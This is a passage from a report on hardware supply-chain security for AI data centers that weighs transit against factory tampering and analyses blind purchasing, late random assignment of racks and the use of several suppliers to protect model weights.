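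Shipping also undoes some of the security work done at the factory. In *Supply Chain Security Talk*, bunnie compares it to a software problem in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used. He likens a company that checks its designs, locks down the assembly line and then sends the product by FedEx to one that compiles its software carefully and then sends it unencrypted over the internet. CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* reports a similar view from John Stewart, then Cisco's security chief, that once Cisco hands equipment to DHL or FedEx, "it's gone".

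The other view is that factories and component makers matter more, because custody that begins at the factory gate preserves whatever the factory built in. bunnie's argument supports this view too. A computer can check a program's hash before running it, but checking hardware the same way would mean examining every transistor and wire, which would probably destroy the device. An implant inside a chip could therefore go undetected through secure shipping and a good acceptance test.

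The best historical evidence for this view is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and weakened the encryption in its products. RAND says this gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. Guarding the machines in transit would not have helped, because they were weakened before they shipped. The pagers that exploded in Lebanon also came from a supplier that Israeli intelligence controlled.

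Evidence that states secretly add circuits in someone else's factory is much weaker. Quinn writes that nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden implant in commercial computing hardware. That claim is too broad, given the NSA's own account of altering network devices in transit, but it is fair for factory implants.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because factory implants would be harder to find. If states had carried out ten such operations, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that none had become public.

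Some of the reasons for preferring to attack in transit are also weaker for AI servers. Sager was talking about products that might end up anywhere, so the attacker has to sort through a huge amount of useless data. By contrast, high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so a state that altered a few dozen AI racks at random would have a good chance of reaching one of them.

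Sager also thought cloud companies were difficult targets, partly because many customers share each machine. Sharing gives little protection to a developer that fills whole racks with its own model. His other reason, that these companies replace their hardware every few years, still applies. An attacker that spends a year getting into a production line may have to start again with the next generation.

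On balance, money is best spent first on securing transit and integration if the likely attacker has no power over the factories. Most documented alterations of genuine products happened after manufacture, and a buyer can arrange the controls for these stages itself. But as those controls improve, a state will have more reason to target the factory instead. The buyer then has to rely on limiting what an altered chip can do, for example by restricting how much data can leave.

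The answer is different for each pair of buyer and state:

- China has legal power over board makers in Guangdong but not over an assembly plant in Texas. Against an American developer, it could give orders to some component makers but would have to recruit people or break in at most later stages.
- The United States has legal power over NVIDIA, American integrators and its own customs service. A Chinese company buying H200 chips under the licence that requires inspection in the United States would have good reason to worry about transit.
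- A European developer buying American racks with Chinese boards has to consider both states.

An American developer may also consider its own government a less important adversary than a foreign one. It should at least make that choice explicitly, because the controls in this section do little against a government that can give orders to the manufacturer, the carrier and the developer.

### Buying without naming the end user

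If an attacker doesn't know which machine to alter, it has to alter many or guess. In a "blind buy", the government buys equipment without the seller knowing who the customer is. Sager called this a standard technique and "an ongoing cat and mouse game". NIST recommends considering blind buys and hiding what the equipment is for, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-05*.

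Cisco's use of unrelated delivery addresses worked on the same principle. Stewart said an agency that didn't know where a router was going would "have to target all of them", according to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015). Some customers avoided delivery by driving to a distributor and collecting the equipment at the door. Stewart didn't claim any of this guaranteed protection.

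How well it works depends on the buyer's share of the market. If the buyer takes a share s of identical units, and an attacker alters k of them at random, the chance that at least one reaches the buyer is

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Buyer's share of all units | Altered units needed for a 50% chance | Altered units needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 6,900 | about 30,000 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
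| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 30% | 2 | 9 |

Buying anonymously gives excellent protection to an embassy that needs a few routers, but very little to a frontier developer that takes 10 percent of a year's racks. The developer probably couldn't stay anonymous anyway, because an order for 1,389 racks needs a large building, a great deal of electricity, and production capacity reserved months in advance.

Anonymity also conflicts with other safeguards. Export rules require NVIDIA and its partners to identify the end user, and an order through an unrelated company looks much like the straw purchases in the Supermicro indictment. A buyer that sends its own employee to seal the crates, or asks for special security features, also reveals its identity. A large developer can still buy network cards and other small items anonymously, telling the manufacturer's compliance staff who it is if the law requires it.

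### Late, random assignment

A buyer that can't hide its order can still hide which racks will do sensitive work by choosing them after they arrive. Suppose 139 of the 1,389 racks will hold the most valuable weights. If the developer chooses them at random after delivery, an attacker who has altered one rack has a 10 percent chance of getting it into that group. For a 95 percent chance of getting at least one altered rack into the group, the attacker would have to alter about 29, and inspectors could discover the tampering in any of them.

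The developer can also concentrate its inspections on the selected racks, which contain 2,502 trays. At eight person-hours each, thorough physical inspections of these trays would take about 20,000 person-hours, or a year's work for ten people. Inspecting the whole fleet would take 100 people a year.

No single employee should be able to influence the draw. Two people from different teams can each write down a random number and seal it in an envelope before either sees the other's. They open the envelopes, add the numbers and use the remainder after division by 1,389 to pick a rack. As long as one of them chose at random and kept the number secret, the other can't control the result. They repeat this until they have enough racks, skipping any they have already picked.

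Random assignment stops working if most of the fleet must hold the weights. If a developer runs its best model on 90 percent of its racks, a single altered rack has a 90 percent chance of being useful to an attacker. The method is more practical for small groups of important devices. A company that needs 40 network encryptors for its most sensitive links could buy 400 for all its sites and pick the 40 at random.

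Late assignment does nothing against an implant that a component maker put in every unit, because any unit chosen will contain it. It therefore defends against selective tampering, mostly in transit and at the integrator.

### Several suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues call for a diverse supply base where feasible. According to NIST, diversity makes it less likely that an adversary will identify and target the supply chain, and limits the damage if one does. Buyers of AI racks have few options because a few companies dominate chip design and manufacture. Two server makers may also buy the same boards from the same factory, so a buyer has to compare their component lists before counting them as separate suppliers.

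Buying from more suppliers can increase the risk of receiving an altered rack. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A developer that buys all its racks from one supplier has a 5 percent chance of receiving altered racks. If it splits the order between two, the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. Fewer racks would be affected, but that helps little if an attacker needs only one.

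Using two suppliers lowers the risk when an attacker has to defeat both suppliers' products. The SL5 Standard requires two encryptors in series on each link between sites. If each has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.05², or 0.25 percent. Developers should use different suppliers for devices that protect or check the same thing, such as encryptors, roots of trust and the instruments in the staging area. Splitting an order for racks between suppliers helps keep deliveries on schedule but is not a good way to protect the weights.
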